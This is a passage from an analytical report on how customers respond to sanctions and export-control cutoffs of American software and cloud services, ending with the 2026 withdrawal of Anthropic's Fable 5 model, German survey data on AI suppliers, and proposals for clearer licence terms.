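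The first licence lasted 90 days. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) extended it to 18 November. Three more extensions, one of only 45 days, took it to 15 May 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) then extended it to 13 August, when it expired. The Department of Commerce had explained in *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) that the licence gave phone operators "time to make other arrangements". Some rural American networks ran on Huawei equipment, and the department wanted them to find other suppliers. By May 2020 it was warning that it might end the licence, according to AJOT's *DOC issues expected final 90 day extension of temporary general license*.

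These terms were public, and officials deliberately kept the renewals short. A rural phone company could read what the licence allowed, but it never knew much more than three months ahead whether the licence would be renewed. Even so, some companies had not replaced their Huawei equipment after a year of warnings. Replacement was expensive, and Congress later provided $1.9 billion to help small carriers pay for it.

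Foreign phone buyers reacted much faster. In June 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said its phone sales outside China had fallen 40% in a month, although the models then on sale still had Google's apps. Many shoppers presumably feared the apps would stop working. Some phone networks had also postponed Huawei launches, so shoppers' choices don't explain the whole fall.

The research firm Canalys estimated that in the second quarter of 2020 Huawei shipped 27% fewer phones outside China than a year earlier, but 8% more inside it. Huawei's phones in China had never come with Google's apps, so the difference suggests that losing those apps caused much of the decline abroad. The comparison is imperfect, because some Chinese buyers chose Huawei out of patriotism and the pandemic closed shops at different times in different countries. Later sales figures are even harder to interpret, because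 from September 2020 American rules also kept most advanced chips from Huawei.

Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and put it on phones in 2021. Early versions ran Android apps, and Huawei first released a phone version that could not in 2024. By then HarmonyOS had overtaken Apple's iOS in China, with 17% of phone sales against 16%, according to the research firm Counterpoint, but few people used it elsewhere. Huawei also replaced the American business software that handled its orders, stock and accounts. In April 2023 it announced that its own program, MetaERP, covered every type of business it did and 80% of its business volume.

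Huawei built substitutes, as critics of export controls had predicted, but it took years and a research budget of more than $20 billion a year. Its phone buyers abroad instead kept Google's software by switching to Samsung or Xiaomi phones. After a cutoff, a Polish company that builds its product on an American AI model could likewise lose clients to a competitor that still has access.

### Adobe in Venezuela

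In August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which barred Americans from dealing with the Venezuelan government. The Treasury explained in its guidance that Americans could still deal with people in Venezuela if nobody under sanctions was involved. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, nevertheless announced in October that it would deactivate every account in the country. It told PetaPixel (2019) that the order prohibited almost all transactions with companies and individuals there.

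Adobe's Venezuelan users had about three weeks to download their files. Adobe first said that the US sanctions order also prevented refunds, then reversed its position within days (Thacker, 2019, *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions*). The Next Web (2019) doubted that the order's wording required such a drastic step. It also noted that Adobe no longer sold permanent copies of its programs, so users couldn't keep working with an old one.

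This looks like over-compliance, though Adobe had some reason to worry. The order covered state-owned companies and anyone acting for the government, and Adobe probably couldn't tell which of its users did design work for the state oil company. It seems to have been less worried about large customers, since it told users that enterprise licences were not affected.

At the end of October, Adobe received a US government licence to provide all its creative and document products in Venezuela, Engadget (2019) reported. Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave users 90 days free. The licence gave Adobe written permission to do much of what the Treasury's guidance already seemed to allow.

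### GitHub in Iran

American sanctions on Iran are much broader than the Venezuelan order and restrict most services to people in the country. A 2014 general licence, D-1, allowed certain software and services for personal communication. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, had to decide how much of its business that licence covered. In July 2019 it restricted accounts in Iran. Public projects stayed available, but users lost private projects and paid services.

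GitHub's restrictions are a weaker example of over-compliance, because a company's private code is not obviously personal communication. GitHub asked the Treasury for its own licence, and announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it could again offer Iranians all its services, free and paid. This was about 18 months after the July 2019 restrictions, according to the dates in The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). The Treasury later widened the general licence. When the United States relaxed its sanctions and export controls on Syria, GitHub began restoring private and paid features there too.

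Iranian programmers were better protected than Adobe's customers in one respect. GitHub uses a system that normally gives each programmer a full copy of a project and its history on their own computer. Anyone with an up-to-date copy could move the code to another site in minutes, but the other programmers were still on GitHub. It is unclear how many Iranians left GitHub, or how many came back in 2021.

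Users locked out of either service could not know how long the provider's licence application would take. Adobe was back in Venezuela within weeks, so a designer there who immediately learned a rival program might have wasted the effort. An Iranian company that expected service to return as quickly would have waited a year and a half.

### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). By the end of the year the sanctions covered eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, but not the court itself. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

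The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court (Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*). Microsoft also confirmed that a sanctioned official had been disconnected (Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft's ICC blockade*). Both statements can be true, because disconnecting one user does not suspend services to the whole court.

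Who disconnected Khan is still in dispute. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the UK Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the decision was the ICC's, because the court can switch its own users on and off (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct an inaccuracy about the company's dealings with the court, but maintained that the ICC decides on its users' access. The answer makes little practical difference to other customers, since whoever closed the account did so because an American company could not safely go on serving Khan.

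The court's staff did not know how far the sanctions reached. Zoé Paris of the Coalition for the ICC, which represents civil society groups, told Justice Info that her colleagues asked themselves every day what "material support" and "providing services" meant. Reuters reported that the court was backing up its evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it. The Dutch government, which hosts the court, talked to the court's suppliers to discourage them from withdrawing more than they had to.

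In October 2025 the International Criminal Court (ICC) confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). This is the best example of a customer leaving an American service because of the threat of losing access. Microsoft had not cut off the court as a whole, and staff could not tell exactly what the US sanctions prohibited.

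The ICC is not a typical customer, though. The American government was openly trying to punish it, and in September 2025 Reuters reported that officials were considering sanctions on the entire court. A translation agency has no comparable reason to expect trouble. And the court feared a full cutoff, so it might have left even if the existing sanctions had been perfectly clear.

The court did not leave all its American suppliers. It was still working with Microsoft in early 2026. Its prosecutors had a five-year, $2.5 million contract from 2022 with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyses evidence, and they used another American company's system as an evidence vault. A court can switch to an open-source word processor fairly easily, but moving years of evidence to a new system is harder because lawyers may later have to prove that nobody altered it during the move.

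In August 2026 the ICC looked for a supplier to provide access to frontier AI models through a gateway, a service that sits between a customer's software and several companies' models and can redirect requests from one to another. Its notice, *EOI 135082 AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway* (2026), did not name any models. The notice suggests that even a court with good reason to distrust American suppliers wanted the option of using the best models, provided it could switch quickly.

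### Nayara Energy and its two suppliers

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity, and the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of its shares. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft cut off the company's email and Teams messaging. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft Cuts Off Cloud Services to Nayara Energy* (Oladimeji, 2025), Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences in full, that it could not reach its own data, and that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff.

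After Microsoft suspended its services, Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for email, but Rediff could not recover the old messages that Microsoft held (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara also sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service two days after the court sent it notice of the case. The refinery reduced its output that month because it was short of storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because of the suspension (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025).

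Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about continuing the service, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The EU had not lifted its sanctions when Microsoft restored the service, so Microsoft had either withdrawn more than the sanctions required or decided to accept some legal risk, and the court never had to decide which. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara dropped its case, but the company told WorldECR (2025) that the court had closed it in the company's favour.

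In October Microsoft promised to tell Indian customers about any foreign government order to suspend their service, and to seek legal remedies to keep it running, according to the news agency PTI. Rediff, which had taken over Nayara's email, published PTI's report as *Microsoft Updates Compliance After Nayara Fiasco*. The promise is useful, but as PTI describes it, it concerns government orders, whereas Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the sanctions.

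Nayara had a longer dispute with SAP, the German company whose software runs many firms' accounts and supply chains. SAP India stopped supporting Nayara in July 2025. Nayara lost expert help and the codes its programmers needed to modify the software, and it told the court that it could not install updates for a change in Indian sales tax. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered SAP India to restore everything.

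SAP had argued that its German parent could face criminal liability under EU law. The judge answered that the contract gave priority to Indian law and that the Indian subsidiary could provide the service itself. The order was interim. In November the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) again reported an order for Nayara's software support to continue.

When Microsoft withdrew its service, Nayara lost access at once because the service ran on Microsoft's computers. When SAP withdrew, Nayara could apparently go on using the software it already had, but that software became less secure and further out of date each month. After a year without support, Nayara was still fighting to get SAP back. A user of a hosted AI model is in the same position as Nayara was with Microsoft, while a company running downloaded weights is closer to Nayara's position with SAP.

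The threat to Nayara came from the EU, and SAP, a German company, cut it off for far longer than an American company did. Customers worried about the US government might choose a European supplier like SAP, but this would put them under European rules instead, which helps only if they have less to fear from those rules.

### The sales that American clouds were expected to lose

Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed that the NSA was collecting data from American internet companies. No export control or sanction was involved, and no customer lost a service, but the leaks gave foreigners a strong reason to distrust American clouds. Analysts soon tried to estimate the cost.

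The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted in August 2013 that American cloud providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. It based the lower figure on losing about 10% of the foreign market to competitors, and the higher one on losing 20%. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016, partly because he expected customers to avoid other countries' providers as well.

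The think tank relied partly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Among respondents outside the United States, 56% were less likely to use an American cloud provider after the leaks, but only 10% had cancelled a project with one. Those who cancelled may have had several reasons.

Amazon's cloud revenue then grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown even faster without the leaks, so this doesn't prove that the forecasts were wrong. Some customers did leave. In 2014, for example, the German government announced that it would end a contract with the American telecommunications company Verizon. In 2015 the think tank argued that the total cost to American technology companies would far exceed its original estimate of $35 billion. But customers did not leave American cloud providers on the scale that the larger forecasts implied.

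### European providers' share of their own market

Market shares are a better test than Amazon's revenue because they show whether European providers grew faster or slower than their American competitors. Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending, found that European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It was still about 15% in Synergy's July 2025 count. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70%, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had about 2% each.

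European providers' revenue roughly tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the whole market grew about sixfold, to €61 billion. Most of them therefore kept their existing business but won too little of the new business to keep their market share.

In July 2020, amid renewed concern about American surveillance, the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States. The ruling left many companies unsure whether they could lawfully use American clouds, but European providers kept losing market share over the next two years.

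Synergy's series starts four years after the Snowden leaks, so it could miss an early shift to European providers. Its July 2025 count also came only two months after the news about Khan's email, and almost a year before Anthropic switched off its models. The levelling-off since 2022 may reflect growing concern about dependence on America, but it began before Trump returned to office, so other causes are at least as likely.

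### Why so few customers moved

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. One obstacle is technical. A retailer in Lyon, for example, may have built its online shop around Amazon's own database and its system for managing passwords and permissions. Another provider can rent the retailer computers and storage within minutes, but the retailer's programmers would have to rewrite and test every part of the shop that depends on Amazon's tools, and European providers may have no equivalent for some of them.

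Contracts add to the cost of switching. Large customers often get a discount for promising to spend a certain amount over several years, so leaving early could mean paying two providers at once. American cloud providers also used to charge customers for moving their data out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped that charge in early 2024 for customers who were leaving altogether, but European providers' market share did not visibly rise, which suggests the charge was not the main obstacle.

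Francesca Musiani, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, told Raconteur that many European firms rely on American clouds and AI models for their scale, performance and maturity. Raconteur's article, *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, also reports a concern that companies worried about foreign control might adopt no new technology at all, in which case they wouldn't appear in any count of customers who switched.

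AI customers are probably less tied to their providers than the evidence from cloud services suggests. A cloud provider often holds the customer's data and runs its programs, while a company that only sends prompts to a model can keep both elsewhere. The Lyon retailer could replace the model that answers its customers' emails much faster than the database behind its shop. If few AI customers switch, the difficulty of moving therefore explains less of it than it does for cloud services, and the quality of the American models explains more.

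### Sovereign clouds from American companies

American companies also kept customers by selling "sovereign clouds", which promise local control over data or operations as protection from the American government. Microsoft tried an early version in Germany after the Snowden leaks. Deutsche Telekom controlled access to the customers' data, so Microsoft could not hand it over on its own. But the service had fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018, saying that customers' needs had changed.

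The current offerings are more ambitious, and European companies are helping to sell them. In May 2026, Thales and Telefónica signed agreements with Google for sovereign clouds in Germany and Spain. The table shows how much protection different arrangements would give if the American government required an export licence for the service. The last column is an inference from how each arrangement works, since no such requirement has tested them.

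| Arrangement | Example | What the order could probably still stop |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's data centre in Europe | Microsoft's ordinary European cloud | The whole service |
| A separate European company that an American one owns | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, open since January 2026 | New software, and perhaps the service itself, although Amazon designed it to run without links to America |
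| A European company running American software | S3NS, which Thales set up with Google in France | New software, repairs and technical help |
| American software on the customer's own machines | Microsoft's Azure Local | Updates and support |

Keeping data in Europe, which many customers ask for first, does not by itself prevent a cutoff. Milward told the British committee that Azure Local can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload", so it offers real but limited protection. He added that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in American courts. The company has also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it loses in court, but it has not promised to ignore a lawful order while the case is under way.

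A copy of ordinary office software on a customer's own machines could remain useful for years after a cutoff. Closed AI models can run this way too. Google has sold its Gemini models for use on customers' own machines since 2025, including machines with no internet connection. A bank with its own copy could keep using it after a cutoff, but it would not get the next version, and within a year its competitors might be using something much better.

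## What did foreign customers do after June 2026?

Anthropic's foreign customers had plenty to complain about in June 2026, but complaining is easier than changing provider, so what companies used in the following months is better evidence than what executives said at the time. *KI aus China?* (2026), a survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, has the most useful figures. Interviewers telephoned 603 companies with at least 20 employees between 6 July and 16 August, just after Fable 5 had returned, and Bitkom compared some of the answers with those from 2025.

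### What politicians and executives said

European politicians reacted within days, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI infrastructure as essential as electricity and warned that whoever controls it can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

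Some accounts were probably exaggerated. The security company ESET claimed that critical systems across Europe had "just… stopped" overnight, but few hospitals or power companies can have depended on a model that had been on sale for three days.

On 3 June, before the shutdown and nine days before Lutnick's letter, the European Commission published Europe's largest plan to reduce its dependence on American technology. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and is targeting about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but it has not confirmed who will pay. Nolan reports that a strong European sovereignty standard would apply to only about 10% of cloud contracts. According to Raconteur, the proposed law on cloud and AI directly affects only public-sector purchases.

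European public bodies had also started replacing American products before the shutdown. The European Parliament had switched from Google to the French search engine Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector work off Microsoft. The shutdown can't have caused these changes, though it may speed up similar ones.

Executives were more cautious than politicians. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cutoff seriously before, but that most of the executives he speaks to still put cost and performance first. The head of UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company, thought the conversation had changed. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in that view because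 UpCloud sells an alternative to American clouds.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, made the prediction closest to the claim about unclear terms. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, he told Gordon (2026) that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States until Washington explained how it would assess frontier models. He named France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Chinese open-weight models. Triolo was speaking four days after the shutdown, and exploring other models takes little commitment. A bank could test Mistral for a month, decide that it was worse, and renew its American contract.

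Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another US company, for help with its cyber defences. Switching would help only if US officials were reacting to Anthropic itself and not to what its models could do.

### German companies' trust in American suppliers

German companies were uneasy about depending on foreign suppliers well before June 2026. ZEW, an economic research institute, surveyed about 1,100 of them in September 2025. Its *Digital Sovereignty* reports that many felt highly dependent on non-European suppliers for software and generative AI, more so than in 2021 or 2024. Two months later, Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025) reported that companies were losing trust in foreign suppliers, above all American ones.

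This earlier trend makes later figures hard to interpret. According to Bitkom's *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), 85% of companies thought Germany depended too much on American cloud providers, up from 78% a year before. Bitkom published this on 17 June, five days after Lutnick's letter, so it had probably done most or all of the interviews before the letter. A reader who saw only the publication date might have attributed the rise to the shutdown.

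By the end of October, 59% of German companies doubted that the United States was reliable, according to Bitkom's *Midterms* (2026). Export licences were only one possible reason. Nolan mentions unexpected tariffs and Trump's demand that Denmark hand over Greenland, either of which could worry a German manufacturer that knew nothing about Fable 5.

In July, the ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, surveyed about 5,600 companies about their dependence on American digital suppliers. The results here are second-hand, from *A survey by the ifo Institute shows high awareness of the risk*, an article Kiara wrote with AI help for the website European Cloud. It reports that 88% of the companies used American cloud services, software or AI, and 31% felt strongly dependent on them. Only 32% considered the dependence very risky. Of the companies aware of the risks, 42% planned to do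 nothing about them.

The other 58% of the risk-aware companies had some kind of plan, which is quite a lot a month after the shutdown. But they mostly preferred cheap, gradual measures, such as switching to a European or open-source product. The questions also covered all American digital services, so a company that answered yes might have been planning to replace its video-call software without having thought about AI models at all.

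### What German companies used

Bitkom asked companies where they would like their AI to come from and what they actually used. It published the preferences in November. The question, as given in IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026), was which countries or regions companies would prefer to use AI from, and they could name several. The table compares those answers with the figures for use, which cover only companies that already use AI.

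| German companies that | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| would prefer American AI | 51% | 41% |
| would prefer French AI | 38% | 46% |
| would prefer Chinese AI | 18% | 12% |
| use ChatGPT | 70% | 76% |
| use Microsoft Copilot | 28% | 35% |
| use Google's Gemini | 22% | 28% |

American AI became more widely used in the same year that it became less popular. In the survey, 46% of companies said they would like to use French AI, but none of the AI users reported using Mistral.

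The companies explained this gap fairly clearly. Although 96% would prefer German AI, 64% would not accept a higher price, fewer features or any other drawback to get it. For those companies, a product's origin seems to matter only when two products are about equally good. This fits the economic theory that unclear licence terms do the most harm where a foreign model is nearly as good as the American one.

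Many more companies were also using AI by then. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) puts the share at 57%, a majority for the first time. Since 76% of those companies used ChatGPT, about 43% of all companies did. In 2025, fewer than half of companies used AI and 70% of those used ChatGPT, so fewer than 35% of all companies used it. Many German companies chose an American provider for the first time in a year when their trust in the United States was falling.

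The two surveys don't rule out an effect from the shutdown, because eleven of the twelve months between them came before it. ChatGPT could have reached 78% by May and then slipped to 76%, and Bitkom would still have reported a rise. A company with an annual contract could also have decided in June to leave and still have been a customer in August. The survey is good evidence against a sudden mass departure, but weak evidence about what happened in the autumn.

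The survey also can't show whether companies left Anthropic. Only 3% of AI users used its Claude models. If 57% of the 603 companies used AI, that is about ten companies out of roughly 340, and Bitkom warned against reading anything into small differences at that level. Most German AI users therefore lost nothing in June, when the American government cut off a supplier they didn't use. They would have had to infer that their own supplier might be cut off too.

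DeepSeek had 2% (about seven companies) and Alibaba's Qwen 1% (about three). These figures may be too low, because Bitkom asked about AI applications. A company that buys a customer-service program may not know which model it uses, and a cheap Chinese open-weight model is a likely candidate. The same problem affects Claude, which many customers use through other companies' software.

### Chinese models were already popular

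Developers abroad were using far more Chinese AI than the German survey suggests, but they had started before the shutdown. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Gordon reports that its four most-used models in the week of 8 June came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 only on the Friday evening of that week, so the withdrawal can't explain the Chinese models' lead.

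OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and many of them are developers watching their costs. The ranking measures how much text models process, so a developer who runs a cheap model all day affects it far more than a law firm that asks an expensive model a few hard questions. Chinese models could therefore lead the ranking even if American companies still earned most of the money.

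Those developers had a strong financial reason to use Chinese models. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, about one-fourteenth as much. A company that generated 100 million tokens a month would have paid nearly $56,000 a year less for V4 Pro's output than for Fable 5's.

Suppose that losing its model would cost this company $100,000, and that it puts the yearly chance of a cutoff at 5%. The expected loss is then $5,000 a year, less than a tenth of what the company would save on price by switching to V4 Pro. If V4 Pro does the job well enough, the company should have switched to save money even before Washington sent a letter. Otherwise, it has to weigh the licence risk against the lower quality of V4 Pro's work.

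The comparison exaggerates the difference for many customers. Anthropic's older models were the ones most of its customers knew, and a model with a lower price per token may use more tokens to finish the same task. But it shows why a rise in the use of Chinese models after June would not, by itself, be evidence that customers feared the licence rules.

Investors' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Shares in Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai or Zhipu, rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the shutdown. The company had posted that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". But it had also just released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and its shares had risen more than 800% since January. One day's trading is therefore not enough to tell how much of the rise was due to Lutnick's actions.

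### How to separate fear of licences from price

Comparing foreign customers with American ones would show how much of a change price could explain. Suppose models from outside the United States rose from 20% to 32% of foreign customers' AI spending between May and November, and from 15% to 23% of American customers' spending. The calculation would be

effect of licence fears = change among foreign customers − change among American customers = 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points.

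Someone who looked only at the foreign customers would have blamed licences for all 12 points. These numbers are invented, but the cloud companies and services such as OpenRouter have the records to calculate real ones.

Even this test has a weakness, because some American companies avoid Chinese models for political reasons, however cheap they are. Their use of these models would then grow more slowly than foreign customers' use even without export licences, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to licences. They could reduce this problem by also looking at American open-weight models. Low prices give American and foreign customers the same reason to download those models, but fear of a cutoff gives foreign customers an extra one.

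The timing of customers' decisions could help separate the effect of an actual cutoff from the effect of unclear terms. If customers respond only to losing a service, they should have switched providers in the second half of June, and many should have come back in July. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for reviewing models. No customer lost access to a model that day, but foreign customers learned that the terms would stay secret. If unclear terms matter on their own, foreign customers should have bought more protection after August than American customers did.

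Slower sales growth abroad would not by itself show that the shutdown drove customers away. Birchall reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in the year before the shutdown. Growth that fast was bound to slow anyway. If it later fell to, say, fourfold, it would be useful to check whether growth had slowed more abroad than in the United States.

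### How good are the alternatives?

DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to Gordon. Anthropic and OpenAI had released those models in February and March 2026, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models. Chinese and American developers have both released stronger models since. In December the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the best American models.

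How much a gap of a few months matters depends on the customer. A company using a model to sort incoming emails was probably satisfied with last winter's models, while a security company looking for software flaws before attackers find them wants the best model available. Some of Anthropic's older models were probably about as good as V4, so a customer who had lost Fable 5 did not need to go to China for a replacement.

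Mistral is French, so an American export order could not simply switch off its service. But its models trail the American ones. In June it was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about one-fortieth of Anthropic's. It also depends on American-designed chips. If the United States stopped supplying them, Mistral's existing machines would keep working, but it would struggle to train larger models or take on many new customers. Nolan cites an estimate from the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, which leaves a European developer few other sources of computing power.

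Customers who buy Mistral's models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud have a French model but an American supplier. If a Spanish insurer bought a model this way, an order to the cloud company could interrupt its service. The insurer could set up the same model on a European host if it had chosen one of the many whose weights Mistral publishes.

Cohere is another option, because it will install its models on a customer's own machines. The company is Canadian but also has offices in the United States, and American export rules apply to nearly everything there. A customer worried about licences should therefore ask where Cohere keeps the weights and who would deliver the next version.

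### Chinese models and American countermeasures

A company that uses DeepSeek's own website or API escapes American control of the service but sends its data to China, which can cause legal problems in the company's home country. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful because it transferred Germans' data to China. A hospital could hardly use such a service for patients' records, however low the price. China may also restrict some exports of its technology under the draft list it published in October.

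Running a Chinese open-weight model in Europe solves the data problem, since the developer never sees the prompts. The customer still has to check the model for security flaws and political bias. A large manufacturer can pay a team to do that. A company with 30 employees will probably rent the model through the cloud and trust the cloud provider's checks.

Most actions American officials could take against Chinese models would affect foreign customers only indirectly. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what suppliers can send to the company but doesn't forbid anyone to download what it publishes. Zhipu still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The November chip rule could delay Chinese developers' next models or slow their hosted services without affecting existing downloads.

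A ban on use inside the United States would be more serious for companies that do business there. Texas, New York and other states have barred DeepSeek from government devices since early 2025. The Commerce Department went further in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, prohibiting it from selling its software in the United States and later from sending updates to existing customers. If Commerce did the same to a Chinese model, a Polish software company that used it and sold its product to American hospitals might have to replace the model or lose those clients. A company with only Polish clients might be unaffected.

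Officials might have political support for such a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, and some members of Congress already see Chinese AI as a security risk. A foreign company that chooses a Chinese model to escape American rules could therefore face other American rules, especially if it hopes to sell in the United States later.

Weights that a company has already downloaded are much harder for either government to cut off, but they gradually fall behind newer models. A sensible company might keep a downloaded model to use for the first few months of a cutoff, and plan to buy a newer one if the cutoff lasts.

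### Who stayed and who hedged

If Germany is representative, most ordinary companies stayed with American AI through the summer. Many probably did so without deciding to accept the licence risk, because they had not lost a service and ChatGPT or Copilot did what they wanted.

Large industrial companies were more likely to hedge by using other models alongside American ones. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data-analysis company ChapsVision confirmed around the time of the shutdown that they used models from Europe, the United States and China, according to Raconteur. Siemens used DeepSeek and Qwen alongside several American and European models. Renault had been working with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the French-founded software company Dataiku.

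These arrangements probably began before June, because a company the size of Siemens could hardly complete the required checks of a new supplier's security, contracts and data handling in the few weeks between the shutdown and the article. The companies may have wanted lower prices or the best model for each task, and got some protection against a cutoff as a by-product.

A customer with several providers may also be less protected than it appears, because a backup provider is useful only for the jobs the customer has prepared it to do. Siemens, for example, might use Qwen to summarise documents and an American model to write software. If it lost the American model, it would still have Qwen, but it might not have tested Qwen on programming.

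Some large companies openly resisted going further. SAP, which itself sells European cloud services, wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Raconteur also reports objections from Volvo and Stellantis. Zach Meyers, who directs research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, said companies with valuable trade secrets were more serious about controlling their technology. He thought this was probably a major reason the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML bought a stake in Mistral in 2025, well before the shutdown.

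Start-ups seem to be the heaviest business users of Chinese models in Germany. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in December, reports that one in five start-ups uses them and that more than a third train their own AI models. The findings fit together because a small company can train an open-weight model further on its own data instead of building one. Start-ups also have little money and few old systems to rewrite. The one-in-five figure doesn't show how many began after June or gave up an American model, so it is weak evidence that licences drove them away.

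The clearest evidence linking foreign customers' behaviour to the June order concerns banks. *Risk.net*'s *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that the temporary restrictions were pushing foreign banks to diversify their providers, because they feared access could end abruptly again. Some European regulators had also privately raised concerns about banks' reliance on a few suppliers. Those concerns give a bank a reason to keep a second provider even if its managers think another cutoff is unlikely.

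Cost appears in the headline alongside the curbs, so licences were not the banks' only motive. A bank could also diversify without leaving Claude, by keeping it for its hardest work and sending routine work to a cheaper model. It would then be better prepared for the next letter.

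## Which licence terms would keep customers without giving up the control?

The foreign banks that diversified after June were protecting themselves against a cutoff that could come without warning and last for an unknown length of time. Officials could remove much of that uncertainty and still keep the power to stop a dangerous model. Lawyers, researchers and companies have proposed several ways to do so, and BIS already uses some of them for other products.

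### Publish the threshold but not the test

Customers can't tell which models officials might restrict next, because the threshold that makes a model "covered" under Trump's June order is secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, while keeping the detailed tests classified. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with published thresholds for encryption key length and computer performance.

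Officials could announce, for example, that they will review any model that breaks into a well-defended company network unaided in more than half of its attempts. They wouldn't have to reveal which networks they use for testing. A customer could then ask its provider how the current model does on similar tests.

A threshold gives developers a reason to aim just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip. A model that succeeds 45% of the time is hardly safer than one that reaches the threshold, since an attacker can try again. De Mooy sees the same weakness in thresholds based on computing power, because developers can split up their training to stay under them, and later fine-tuning can add abilities without crossing them. The best response is to set the threshold well below the level that worries officials and use it only to choose which models to examine. Keeping the test networks secret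 also makes it hard for developers to aim for exactly 49%.

A fixed test also goes out of date quickly. A score that only the best model could reach in June might be within reach of a free model by December, and restricting the closed model would then achieve little. Officials could review the threshold every six months, on published dates. They would still need a way to act on dangers the test doesn't cover, so a published threshold can only reduce customers' doubt.

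### A public entry instead of a private letter

Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. BIS created the category for items, including emerging technologies, that warrant control but that no existing entry covers (BIS, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, 2012).

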